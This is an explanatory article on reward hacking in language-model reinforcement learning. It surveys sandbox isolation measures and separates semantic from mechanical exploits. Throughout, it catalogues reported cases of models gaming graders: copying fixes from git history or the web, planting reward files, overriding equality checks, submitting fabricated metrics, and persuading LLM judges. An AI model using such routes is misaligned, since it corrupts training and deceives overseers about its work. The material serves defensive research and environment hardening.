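# Reward exploits that isolation cannot prevent

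## How training environments pay rewards and how they are locked down

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Developers of large language models rely on it for coding and other work that a program can score. The score only stands in for what the developers want, and a model sometimes finds a way to earn it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Much of the defence against it consists of isolating the model from the answers, the scoring program and the open internet.

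### The parts of an environment

The model in training is usually called the policy, because mathematically it is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a process in which the policy gets a task and a set of allowed actions, attempts the task, and receives a score from a grader. The grader is typically automatic, such as a test suite or a second language model that compares the work with written criteria, but it can also be a person.

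A policy that writes software acts through tool calls, such as reading a file, replacing lines or running a shell command. A language model only produces text, so ordinary code called the harness has to run the tools. In the loop Gui (2026) describes in *Coding or Cheating?*, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far, executes any tool calls in the reply, appends their output to the history, and repeats until a reply contains no tool call. The commands run in a sandbox, a disposable container with its own file system. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, the sandbox is sealed off from the internet so that the policy can't fetch answers or cause harm.

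A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The submission is whatever the grader examines at the end, such as a patch, a file or an answer, and the reward is the number the grader returns. The documentation for Harbor, a framework for running such tasks, describes a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script.

### One coding task from prompt to reward

Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) includes a task in which the policy has to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. On Windows, pytest lowercases a file path, which breaks the import of a configuration file.

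Tasks like this usually come from public software projects' records of bug reports and fixes. The environment's builders take the repository as it stood before a fix (the base commit), the text of the bug report, and a set of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail at the base commit and pass after the fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after it, so they catch patches that fix the bug but break something else. Xiaomi's team runs the tests with and without the reference fix and checks that the outcomes stay the same over eight reruns, so that flaky tests don't make rewards random.

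The policy receives the bug report and the repository. It searches for the relevant code, edits it, runs any checks it chooses, and submits the result. A rollout may take up to 150 actions in *One to More, More to One* (2026), which trains on tasks of this kind. After submission, the grader runs the hidden tests. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, which is very little information about a rollout that is roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long in Xiaomi's runs.

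To get a usable signal out of that, the trainer has the policy attempt the same task many times, 16 in Xiaomi's case, and compares the attempts. Write $R_i$ for the reward of rollout $i$ and $\bar R$ for the average over the group. The rollout's advantage is $A_i = R_i - \bar R$. Leaving out some correction factors, the update moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}),$$

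where $q$ is the task, $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token that the policy wrote in rollout $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy gave to that token. Tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable. Tokens from rollouts with a negative one become less so.

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Every token in a passing rollout gets the same +0.75: the edit that fixed the bug, but also the detour through an irrelevant file. (If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing, so trainers drop it.)

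Now suppose one of those four passes came from a copied fix. Xiaomi's team recorded a rollout on the pytest task in which the policy considered whether a more recent fix existed, installed a newer release, pytest 5.4.3, and read its source code. A patch copied from that release would pass the hidden tests, and the update would strengthen the install command exactly as much as honest debugging. When Xiaomi's grader confirms such a case, it sets the reward to zero before computing the average. In the example, that leaves three passes and an average of 0.1875, and the copying rollout ends up at −0.1875. This correction applies only to cheating that the grader detects.

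### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing what the task's designer intended, regardless of motive. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces the problem to training that optimizes proxies, such as passing unit tests instead of working code, or user ratings instead of helpful conversation. One of its older examples is a boat in a racing game that speeds in circles collecting power-ups and never completes the race, with no apparent plan to cheat.

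The pytest case may look odd under this definition, since the copied patch works. *One to More, More to One* distinguishes verifier exploitation, which changes or bypasses the tests so that a wrong solution is rewarded, from solution leakage, which recovers the real fix from somewhere the policy was not supposed to look. A leaked fix may be good code, but rewarding it trains the policy to search for published answers instead of debugging, which is what the designer wanted to train. The working definition in *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trains a small coding model, covers both, along with any other strategy that raises the score without solving the stated problem. No particular barrier corresponds to this last, broader category.

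### The standard boundaries

An isolation boundary is a technical barrier that limits what the policy can read, change or contact during a task. Six kinds are common.

The simplest safeguard keeps the answers on a separate server that the sandbox cannot read. This stops the policy from opening the answer file, but the answers can still leak through feedback. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found that SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of coding tasks, returned the names of the hidden tests after every failed submission. Their version now returns only correctness, scores and counts.

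Hidden tests need more care because they have to run against the policy's code. The harness usually adds them to the sandbox only at grading, so the policy cannot read or rewrite them beforehand. Zarov and colleagues copy them into a random directory at submission and delete them afterwards. Where the repository already contains test files, the harness can overwrite the policy's edits with the official versions. According to the judging instructions in *FrogNano*, an edit to one of those files may then show intent but cannot change the score. Without such a defence, policies edit test files fairly often. *LEGO-RL* (2026), another training project, reports an incidence of between 2.4% and 19.4%.

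Version-control history can also leak the fix. Git, the program that manages these repositories, stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits. Builders usually clone the whole project and then reset it to the base commit. As Gui explains, a reset moves a pointer and deletes nothing. The later commits, including the fix, stay in Git's storage until a clean-up removes them, and a policy can find them by listing all commits or searching the raw storage. In *LEGO-RL*, the incidence of history reading was 4.6% to 20.5% before defences were added. A proper cleaning resets the files, removes the other branches and the later tags, expires Git's log of where its pointers used to be, and then prunes every object that nothing refers to. Code can also leak through files outside Git's history. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model found the code it was supposed to write in a leftover build directory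 and copied it.

These measures don't help if the policy can download the fix. After Zarov and colleagues scrubbed the history in the OpenSWE task collection, they found in one audit that 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. Cutting network access stops this, but some tasks require installing packages or downloading models. The Avalon-M1 environments therefore send traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows or denies each request by host, path and method. The rules are looser during setup and tighten before the agent's first command. They also have to fit the task. For example, the public package server for the Go language will serve any later commit of the repository that the policy is trying to repair.

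Some things, such as compilers and input files, have to stay in the sandbox during the work, so the environment needs to check their integrity. These checks should run outside the sandbox, because the policy could replace a checker inside it. An outside server can compare the current state with a record from before the rollout. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the verifier also compares the grading program with its official release and flags attempts that leave altered system packages behind.

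Grading in a separate container keeps much tampering from affecting the reward. Harbor (2026) introduced this as an option in May. Only files that the task declares in advance pass from the agent's sandbox to the grader's, so running processes and altered libraries stay behind, but the grader cannot examine anything outside the declared files. The evaluator in *One to More, More to One* similarly extracts the source patch, starts a fresh sandbox from the original image, applies the patch, and only then adds the hidden tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) also guards against a policy that keeps tests from running, by setting the reward to zero if a test group runs fewer cases than it declares.

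These barriers work, at least against models that search for the answer. Gui tested current coding models on 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM in a sandbox with no network, read-only files and a pruned Git history. Nearly every model searched for the answer, some of them through Git's raw storage and across the whole disk, but the sandbox stopped them from finding it. Gui does not count reproducing a fix from memory as cheating. No sandbox could prevent that, because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins.

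Installing and repairing such barriers is a large part of environment hardening, which means changing an environment so that known exploits no longer earn reward. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that when a recorded exploit stops working, this shows only that one route is closed. Xiaomi searched for other routes with a dedicated "hack agent" that probed each environment. The team closed the routes the agent found and repeated the cycle until it found nothing more. The share of rollouts with hacking stayed below 2% throughout the final training runs, again counting only hacking the grader confirmed.

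### The Avalon-M1 threat model

The company General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model, to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. Its November 2026 report contains an unusually explicit threat model, which starts from the assumption that the policy will use any capability the environment exposes.

The agents in a team share a root shell, meaning an administrator's command line, inside a sandbox that runs on gVisor (software that puts its own kernel between a container and the host machine). The sandbox withholds a few powers. The agents cannot trace processes, for example, or set the clock. Within those limits they can rewrite almost any file, including the compilers, the system libraries, the inputs to grading and even the program through which the platform runs commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox. They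 trust the gVisor kernel, the environment server and the platform services outside. Four rules follow:

1. Reference answers stay on the environment server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only for grading.
2. If the task demands a program from scratch, the grader inspects the source and the build before it runs the program. The need for this became clear when a supposed Rust version of Redis, a database server, turned out to launch a Python server.
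3. The environment server judges integrity. It fetches a list of the compilers and graded inputs with the time each file last changed, and compares this with a baseline from setup. An agent can reset a file's modification time, but Linux keeps a separate change time, and faking that would require control of the clock.
4. Network rules live outside the sandbox, where no agent can edit them.

The team rejected two other designs. Hashing the checking tools to see whether an agent has replaced them would be circular, because the hash would come from tools in the same sandbox. Building and grading on the environment server would make tampering in the sandbox irrelevant, but it would run the agent's code next to the reference answers. The team acknowledges that its chosen design also has a gap. Some checks still use ordinary tools inside the sandbox, and an agent that replaced several of them in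 a coordinated way could hide its changes from the fingerprint. The team has not seen this happen, and a log outside the sandbox records every tool call, so a scan should reveal it.

### A planted reward file

In many environments, the test script reports its result by writing a file. Under the Harbor task format, for instance, the script must write a number to a reward file at a fixed location inside the environment. In the Avalon-M1 audits, Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read a reward file that the agent could plant.

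In this kind of exploit, the policy works out where the reward file belongs and writes the top score there. If the test script then crashes or otherwise fails to overwrite the file, the runner reads the planted score and reports it as the grade, whatever code was submitted.

The exploit depended entirely on write access to a file that the runner trusted, so removing that access eliminates it without better tests. In *sudo L7*, the grade comes from the grader's own output instead of a file that the agent could modify, and the verifier flags any reward file that exists too early. Grading in a fresh container also works, because the planted file stays in the old sandbox, where nothing reads it. Honest rollouts receive the same reward as before.

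### When every boundary holds

Suppose all six boundaries hold on the pytest task. The policy has no network access, cannot see later commits or the hidden tests, and cannot tamper with the grader. It reads the bug report, edits files it is allowed to edit, and submits a patch. A fresh container applies the patch and runs the genuine tests, which all pass, so the reward is 1. The boundaries ensure that the policy did not look up the patch during the rollout and that the tests ran as written, but not that those tests would fail a patch that leaves the bug in place. This leaves open how much reward a policy can still collect without doing the task, using only permitted actions and an untampered grader.

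## What separates a semantic exploit from a mechanical one

Removing write access stops a policy from writing a fake score, but the policy can still submit a bad patch that passes the real tests. These two exploits need separate names and a way to tell them apart.

### Work that meets the intent and work that the grader accepts

Let $X$ be the set of everything the policy could submit for a task. Let $T$ be the submissions that meet the designer's intent, and let $A$ be the submissions that the grader accepts when it runs as designed. A perfect grader would have $A = T$. Real graders make two kinds of error. They reject some good work, which is the set $T \setminus A$ (in $T$ but not in $A$), perhaps because a hidden test expects a function name that the task never mentions. They also make false acceptances, rewarding work that falls short of the intent, which is the set $A \setminus T$.

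A semantic exploit is a submission in $A \setminus T$ that the policy reached using only permitted actions. The grader works exactly as its builders wrote it, but they defined $A$ too broadly.

A mechanical exploit can change the set of submissions the grader accepts from $A$ to $A'$. The exploit is then a submission in $A'$ that was not in $A$. With a planted reward file, $A'$ is all of $X$, since any code gets the top score. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes a run in which OpenAI's model o3 overrode the equality operator in PyTorch, the library the scoring code relied on, so that every comparison with the right answer came out true.

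A mechanical exploit can also leave $A$ unchanged and bring in information that a boundary could have withheld, such as the source code of a newer pytest release. If the patch copied from that release is correct, it lies in both $T$ and $A$, so no set difference picks it out. If $T$ instead ranges over whole rollouts, so that writing the fix oneself is part of the intent, the copied patch falls in $A \setminus T$ with the semantic exploits, even though a network rule would have stopped it. The definition therefore has to cover how the policy got the submission as well as what the submission is. An exploit is mechanical if the submission depends on information that a boundary could have withheld, regardless of the submission's quality.

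*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean semantic exploit in logic puzzles given to language models. Each puzzle describes some trains and the colours of their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only that the submission gave the right label to every train in the puzzle. Some models trained by reinforcement learning listed the answers instead of submitting a rule ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on). Here $T$ contains general rules and $A$ contains anything that reproduces the labels, so the list is in $A$ but not in $T$. The models did this without tampering with anything or seeing any information from outside the puzzle.

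Helff and colleagues exposed the lists by renaming the trains and checking the same submission again, since only a general rule still works under the new names. They also trained two copies of one base model that differed only in the verifier. Under the label check, a gap opened in mid-training between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned after renaming, and it kept widening. Building renaming into the verifier shrank $A$, which removed the exploit without adding any barrier and kept the gap near zero.

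Some developers already handle the two problems separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training pipeline that combined separate grading and cleaned repository histories with a model-based judge that checked every passing submission for reward hacking. Other judges looked for passing solutions that exploited gaps in the tests ($A \setminus T$) and for hidden tests that rejected good work ($T \setminus A$) because they required unsupported assumptions.

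### The counterfactual test

Nobody can write out $T$ or $A$ for a real task, but most cases can be classified without them by asking two questions about the individual rollout. With perfect isolation, could the agent still have produced this output, and would the grader still have rewarded it? Perfect isolation means that the grader runs as designed and that, during the task, the policy can reach only what the task requires. If both answers are yes and the work misses the intent, the exploit is semantic. If either answer is no, it is mechanical.

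The planted reward file fails the reward criterion because, without it, the grader would have scored the code itself. The fix from the newer pytest release fails the production criterion, unless the policy could have worked out the fix itself, in which case it didn't need to copy it. The list of eastbound trains meets both criteria. Its contents are in the puzzle, so no barrier can withhold them without withholding the puzzle.

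"Could" should mean here that some permitted route to the output exists that doesn't depend on anything isolation would remove. If it only meant that the policy is able to type the string, almost no copying would count as mechanical, and if it meant "would", the test would depend on the policy's habits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an episode where the distinction matters. The task was a five-step machine-learning pipeline, and a submission checker looked for three performance figures in a report and for a file containing the trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code and noticed that it never opened the model file, so the model submitted made-up but plausible figures with an empty file, and passed. If the checker's code had been hidden, the model might not have thought of this, but it could still have made the same submission and passed. The empty model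 file is therefore a semantic exploit, even though reading the checker's code prompted it.

Being able to see the scoring function may still affect how often a model exploits it. METR found that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring function as on its broader task suite. METR notes that the research tasks may also have been harder and used different scaffolding.

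Evaluators can close a mechanical exploit and rerun the task, so they don't have to guess how the agent would have done without it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* reports three such repairs. In one, an agent had read the fix for a bug out of the Git history. After the repair, the recorded command retrieved nothing, and fresh runs passed honestly. In another, three models had each downloaded a description of an industrial robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. Each model then made three new attempts with the network closed, and only one of the nine passed. The models could therefore do the Git task without the leaked fix, but they mostly needed the download to pass the robot task.

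Reruns only approximate perfect isolation, though. In the remaining case, an early repair closed the Git route but left a readable copy of a withheld test elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new attempts read it. A rerun also shows what the policy tends to do under the new conditions, which doesn't necessarily tell us what it could have done in the disputed rollout.

### Cases that strain the test

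In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent has to extract matching trace identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the task directory, found an index meant for the grader, and copied the identifiers from it, using only two tool calls. Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately, so the run counts as both a correct solution and a leak. Without the directory, the same agent solved the task honestly. The exploit is mechanical because the agent took the answer from the grader's index. It can't be semantic, since the identifiers are correct and the grader accepted nothing it should have refused. Read literally, the test would wrongly classify it as semantic, because the agent could have produced the same identifiers without the leak and the grader would have rewarded them.

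Jain's audit in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that one Claude model retrieved the fix instead of deriving it in 63% of its successful solutions on a coding benchmark. Scores dropped sharply once the history was sealed and internet access was restricted.

Leaked information can also combine with a weak check. On one task in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, the user disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent invented a constant that made its calculation produce a result starting with those characters, and it got full credit. The exploit needed both the hint, which a boundary could have withheld, and a grader that would accept a tuned answer, so removing either would have prevented it. The test reasonably classifies this exploit as mechanical, but that label hides the fault in the grader.

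In the from-scratch tasks of the Avalon-M1 environments, a supposed Rust version of Redis started a Python server. A runtime jail should have prevented this, but Zarov and colleagues found that it had never engaged. The tool behind the jail failed when run as root, and the grader then silently ran the server with access to the whole file system. A copy of Python had also survived in the container, outside the usual search path. This exploit is mechanical because, with a working jail and no Python, the launch fails and so does the server.

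The mechanical exploit has a close relative that is not mechanical, in which an agent could compile an interpreter into its own program. A jail limits what a program does while it runs but not what it contains, so Zarov and colleagues rejected runtime isolation as the main defence. Their build-time inspection rejects code that bypasses Rust's safety rules, bars the finished binary from importing functions that start other programs, and reads the compiler's record of what it linked. These checks narrow $A$. They catch both exploits, so the kind of repair that works can't be used to tell which kind of exploit it was.

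In a task to write a C compiler, one submission produced programs that called gcc, the standard C compiler, when they ran. This worked because the compiled programs ran outside the jail. Whether perfect isolation would prevent the exploit depends on how finely isolation can divide permissions. The task needs gcc in the sandbox to assemble and link the output, so if isolation can only include or exclude a tool entirely, the exploit still works and is semantic. If isolation can allow gcc for linking but deny it to the finished program, the exploit is mechanical. This finer boundary seems the better standard wherever builders could install it, but it would not stop an agent from running gcc during development, which the task allows, and storing the results in its submission.

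A Go program in the same family was supposed to be a new Markdown parser, but the agent had copied a Markdown library out of the Go installation and renamed the package. Whether this exploit is mechanical depends on whether the builders could have removed that library without breaking the Go compiler.

In a cricket-betting environment, the model won 61.8% of its bets, compared with 57.5% for a calibrated market. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with hindsight, since the model may have read about the matches in pretraining. Any single winning bet could have been good judgement, so only the win rate over many bets looks suspicious.

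A sandbox cannot withhold the results of old matches from a model that remembers them, just as it cannot withhold a fix the model has memorised. The bets would still be rewarded under perfect isolation, so they strictly count as semantic under the test if the task was to forecast. The label fits badly, though, because a winning bet is not flawed as a bet. The designer wanted forecasting skill, and profit on old matches is a poor measure of that when the model may remember the results. Isolation could be stretched to cover the pretraining data, which would make the case mechanical, but that boundary would have to be in place before anyone designed the task. The team working on a catastrophe insurance simulator instead altered the historical storms slightly so that the model could not recognise the season.

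If an answer tells an LLM judge to award full marks and the judge complies, the exploit is semantic, because writing text is a permitted action and nobody has altered the judge's weights or instructions. The text need not contain an instruction. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned during training to overwhelm the judge with complex-looking code. Calling these exploits semantic is open to doubt, because persuading a judge might count as changing $A$. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) addresses the same question about human users whom a model manipulates into giving good ratings. It calls this gaming and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, but acknowledges that the mathematics permits either description. A workable test is whether the next submission faces the same grader. If it does, $A$ has not changed, but contained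 more than the designer thought.

A policy often does its best, overlooks a bug, and passes every test anyway. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) scored long engineering tasks both on cases the agents could test against and on hidden ones. One software attempt in seven passed every check available during development and scored zero on the hidden workloads. A grader that used only the visible checks would have wrongly accepted all of those attempts. Reviewers found attempted exploits in only 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%), so most of the failures were presumably honest mistakes. The sets and the counterfactual test both classify an accepted bug as semantic, but it is harder to accept calling it an exploit.

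### Should the definition require intent?

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* calls a pass unearned if the work falls short, and uses the word "violation" only for cases with evidence of a mechanism, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. An act that is deceptive in itself needs no separate proof of intent. The practical reason for the distinction is that the two call for different repairs. In one case, an agent wrote all seven of the tests it was asked for, and they ran successfully, but it put them in a new file although the grading criteria named an existing one. It passed anyway. That grader needs fixing, but there is no sign that the agent was trying to cheat. Cole and colleagues likewise set a score to zero only if the model cheated intentionally and the exploit reached the graded work.

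A model's answers, behavior and written reasoning can all provide evidence of its intent. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its reward-hacking plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs. The rate was 95% when it was told to use only methods that the designer likely intended and 70% when it was told not to reward hack, with 20 runs for each prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which studies cheating in games, reports that models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and that a model that had hacked once almost always did it again.

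How a model views an exploit may also affect how training changes the model. Anthropic found that learning to reward hack made a model more prone to deception and sabotage elsewhere. Rogero recounts that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced this effect. The technique has gaps, and why it works is poorly understood. But the same rewarded behaviour had different effects depending on how the instructions framed it, a difference that a definition based only on outputs would not capture.

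NIST, the US standards institute, holds instead that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent. An evaluation that accepts bad work measures the wrong thing whether or not the model meant to exploit it. *SpecBench* (2026) takes the same approach, measuring the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests. The argument also applies to training, because the update rule has no term for motive. If sloppy work passes more often than it should, training reinforces it.

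Intent is also hard to establish. On some tasks in METR's tests, o3 reliably judged its hacks to be in line with the user's wishes. On another task, which allowed only a few operations, models often used forbidden ones, and METR could not tell whether this was a learned strategy or they had forgotten the instruction. Models also often looked for answer files that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but doubted that it was really cheating. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, but the model often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. DeepSeek-R1-Zero described its empty model file as a way to produce a valid submission under time constraints. Human reviewers disagree too. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, two authors sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate, unearned and reward hacking. They agreed on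 31, and the same person was harsher in all eight disagreements.

Another problem with relying on intent is that most of the evidence for it comes from what models write. Training that penalizes visible scheming can lead a model to keep using the exploit but stop writing about it. Under a definition that required intent, this would look like an improvement.

On balance, it is better to leave intent out of the definition and record it separately where there is evidence. Whether a barrier could have prevented an exploit depends on the route, which is the same whether the exploit was deliberate or accidental. Leaving intent out means that an honest bug that gets accepted counts as a semantic exploit, which affects any estimate of how common these exploits are.

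### Neighbouring distinctions

The distinction between semantic and mechanical exploits resembles several older distinctions but doesn't match any of them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a misspecified reward, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also counts influencing how a reward function is trained or updated as tampering. Gaming is close to the semantic class and tampering is close to changing $A$, but stealing an answer is neither. NIST calls this solution contamination and pairs it with grader gaming, in which an agent exploits gaps in automated scoring. Neither category is specific to agents that rewrite the grader.

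The most closely related distinction appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), which collected 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems and sorted the reward hacks by what was at fault. In some, the reward signal was flawed. For example, agents in the dungeon game NetHack were rewarded for points, so they stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of pursuing the amulet. In others, the reward was reasonable but the environment was under-constrained, so agents could use a glitch or an omission to bypass the challenge. A flawed reward usually needs to be replaced, while an under-constrained environment usually needs bug fixes or explicit rules. *AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints define a task together.

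Their flawed-reward cases are nearly all semantic. The NetHack agents followed the game's rules, and the score counted what it was meant to count. Exploits of an under-constrained environment can also be semantic. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the physics engine let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environmental weakness, but the seekers used only the moves available to them, stole no information, and did not alter the scoring. Sealing off the grader and the answers would not have stopped them, so box surfing is semantic under the counterfactual test.

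The same experiment contains a case that the researchers say could have gone in either of their classes. In an early version, the playing field had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers repaired both the environment and the reward by adding outer walls and a penalty for straying too far. Under the counterfactual test, this exploit is clearly semantic too. The outer walls changed the rules of the game, not the agents' access to its scoring, so they were not an isolation boundary even though they resemble one.

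That reply is less convincing in another of their cases. An agent learned to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. It exploited errors in the imitation by moving in a way that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. But the agent could also see the network's hidden states, which the researchers compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. A boundary could have withheld those states and left the agent with only the picture on the screen. The counterfactual test depends on whether the agent would still have found the same trick, and only another training run could settle that.

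## The argument that isolation cannot remove semantic exploits

The argument has four premises:

1. Isolation controls what the policy can reach and whether the grader runs as its builders wrote it.
2. Isolation does not change which submissions an intact grader accepts.
3. Practical graders accept some submissions that miss the intent, and a policy can produce some of these using only permitted actions.
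4. Training makes accepted submissions more likely.

If all four claims hold, semantic exploits can survive any amount of isolation. The claims about isolation are close to true by definition, but those about graders and training hold only for some tasks.

### What isolation leaves in place

Isolation can remove some semantic exploits, because taking away tools and information shrinks the set of submissions the policy can produce. Let $X_I$ be the submissions it can still produce under isolation $I$. The remaining semantic exploits are $X_I \cap (A \setminus T)$, and enough isolation could in principle empty this set. But a submission is usually text, and a policy that is free to write a good submission can also write bad ones. Isolation mostly stops exploits that need outside knowledge, and many bad submissions can be written without such knowledge.

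In one Avalon-M1 environment, the task was to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Zarov and colleagues found that a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score. In a graphics-driver task, the expected result was failure in 93% of the visible compilation cases. The three top-scoring drivers scored 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.37 for the best honest driver, and about 80% of their scores came from a compile function that always failed. The team fixed constant-answer problems like these in 16 environments.

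Even a perfect answer key can have this weakness. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists small answer spaces, such as true/false questions, as a natural source of reward hacking. A policy that guesses on true/false questions gets the reward about half the time.

Builders can repair these graders, for example by rewarding only performance above that of a constant answer, or by generating fresh test cases. So the examples show only that many graders accept bad work. Two mathematical results seem to support the stronger conclusion that every grader must.

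### When a proxy reward is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a policy can earn more of one reward while doing worse on another. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average reward under the proxy, which is what the grader pays. The two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if that set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

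$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable. This definition allows ties, so the proxy may give the same reward to two policies even though the designer prefers one.

For the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies in the same order.

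A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space of these visit counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other, and a policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can take that step. The same holds among near-optimal policies and among nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room for small steps in every direction.

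The result also holds regardless of what actions do in the environment. An isolation boundary changes only what actions do, so the theorem still applies in the isolated environment.

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, are the exception. For any true reward, a finite set allows some proxy that is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

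Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. A proxy reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

### Three policies and a coin flip

A made-up bug-fixing task shows both the exception and the general result. Suppose the policy chooses once whether to submit a real fix, a partial fix that happens to pass the tests, or nothing.

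| Policy | True value $J_1$ | Reward from the tests $J_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 1 | 1 |
| Partial fix | 0.4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between real fix and nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only the three fixed policies are available, the tests never reverse the designer's ranking. They only fail to tell the real fix from the partial one, so the pair is unhackable. (Each policy puts all its weight on a different action, so the visit counts form a triangle and the corrected theorem applies.)

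If the coin flip is added, moving from it to the partial fix raises the reward from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the true value from 0.5 to 0.4, so the pair is hackable. The coin flip is fairly realistic, since a policy in training often solves a task in some attempts and fails in others. The calculation does not depend on what the policy can access.

The exception is fragile too. If a flaky test rejected the real fix one time in ten, the real fix would earn 0.9 on average and the partial fix would still earn 1, so the pair would be hackable without any coin flip.

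Still, the theorem relies on a definition that counts a tiny reversal, or one that training would never reach, as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, yet the definition counts the low proxy reward for doing so. They call their definition arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. It's also unclear how well the theorem fits language models. A model's parameters can reach only a thin slice of all possible policies, and Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem's conclusion holds for some infinite sets of policies without volume but not for others.

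### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the informal version of the same worry, is that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimizes it. Skalse and colleagues attribute the law to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary management. The law describes a tendency, without exact conditions for when it must hold.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, applies the law to training. It calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective, and cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues in support. The theorem doesn't show that hacking is inevitable, only that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found that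 optimization led to reward hacking in five.

### Rice's theorem and graders that demand a proof

The Qwen team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which covers properties of what a program does, such as "sorts every list correctly", rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. When the designer's intent is a property of this kind, a grader that sees only the program cannot achieve $A = T$.

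However, a grader can prevent semantic exploits without $A = T$. These exploits all lie in $A \setminus T$, so it is enough for $A$ to lie inside $T$. A grader that rejects everything meets this condition but is useless. A more useful grader requires a proof of correctness along with the program. Deciding whether an arbitrary program is correct may be impossible, but Rice's theorem doesn't apply to checking a written proof, which is routine because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the rules.

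The price is false rejections. The grader turns away correct programs that come without a proof, and in any fixed, sound proof system some correct programs have no proof at all. (Rice's theorem also has no force when a task fixes a finite set of inputs and a time limit, since a grader could in principle try every input.)

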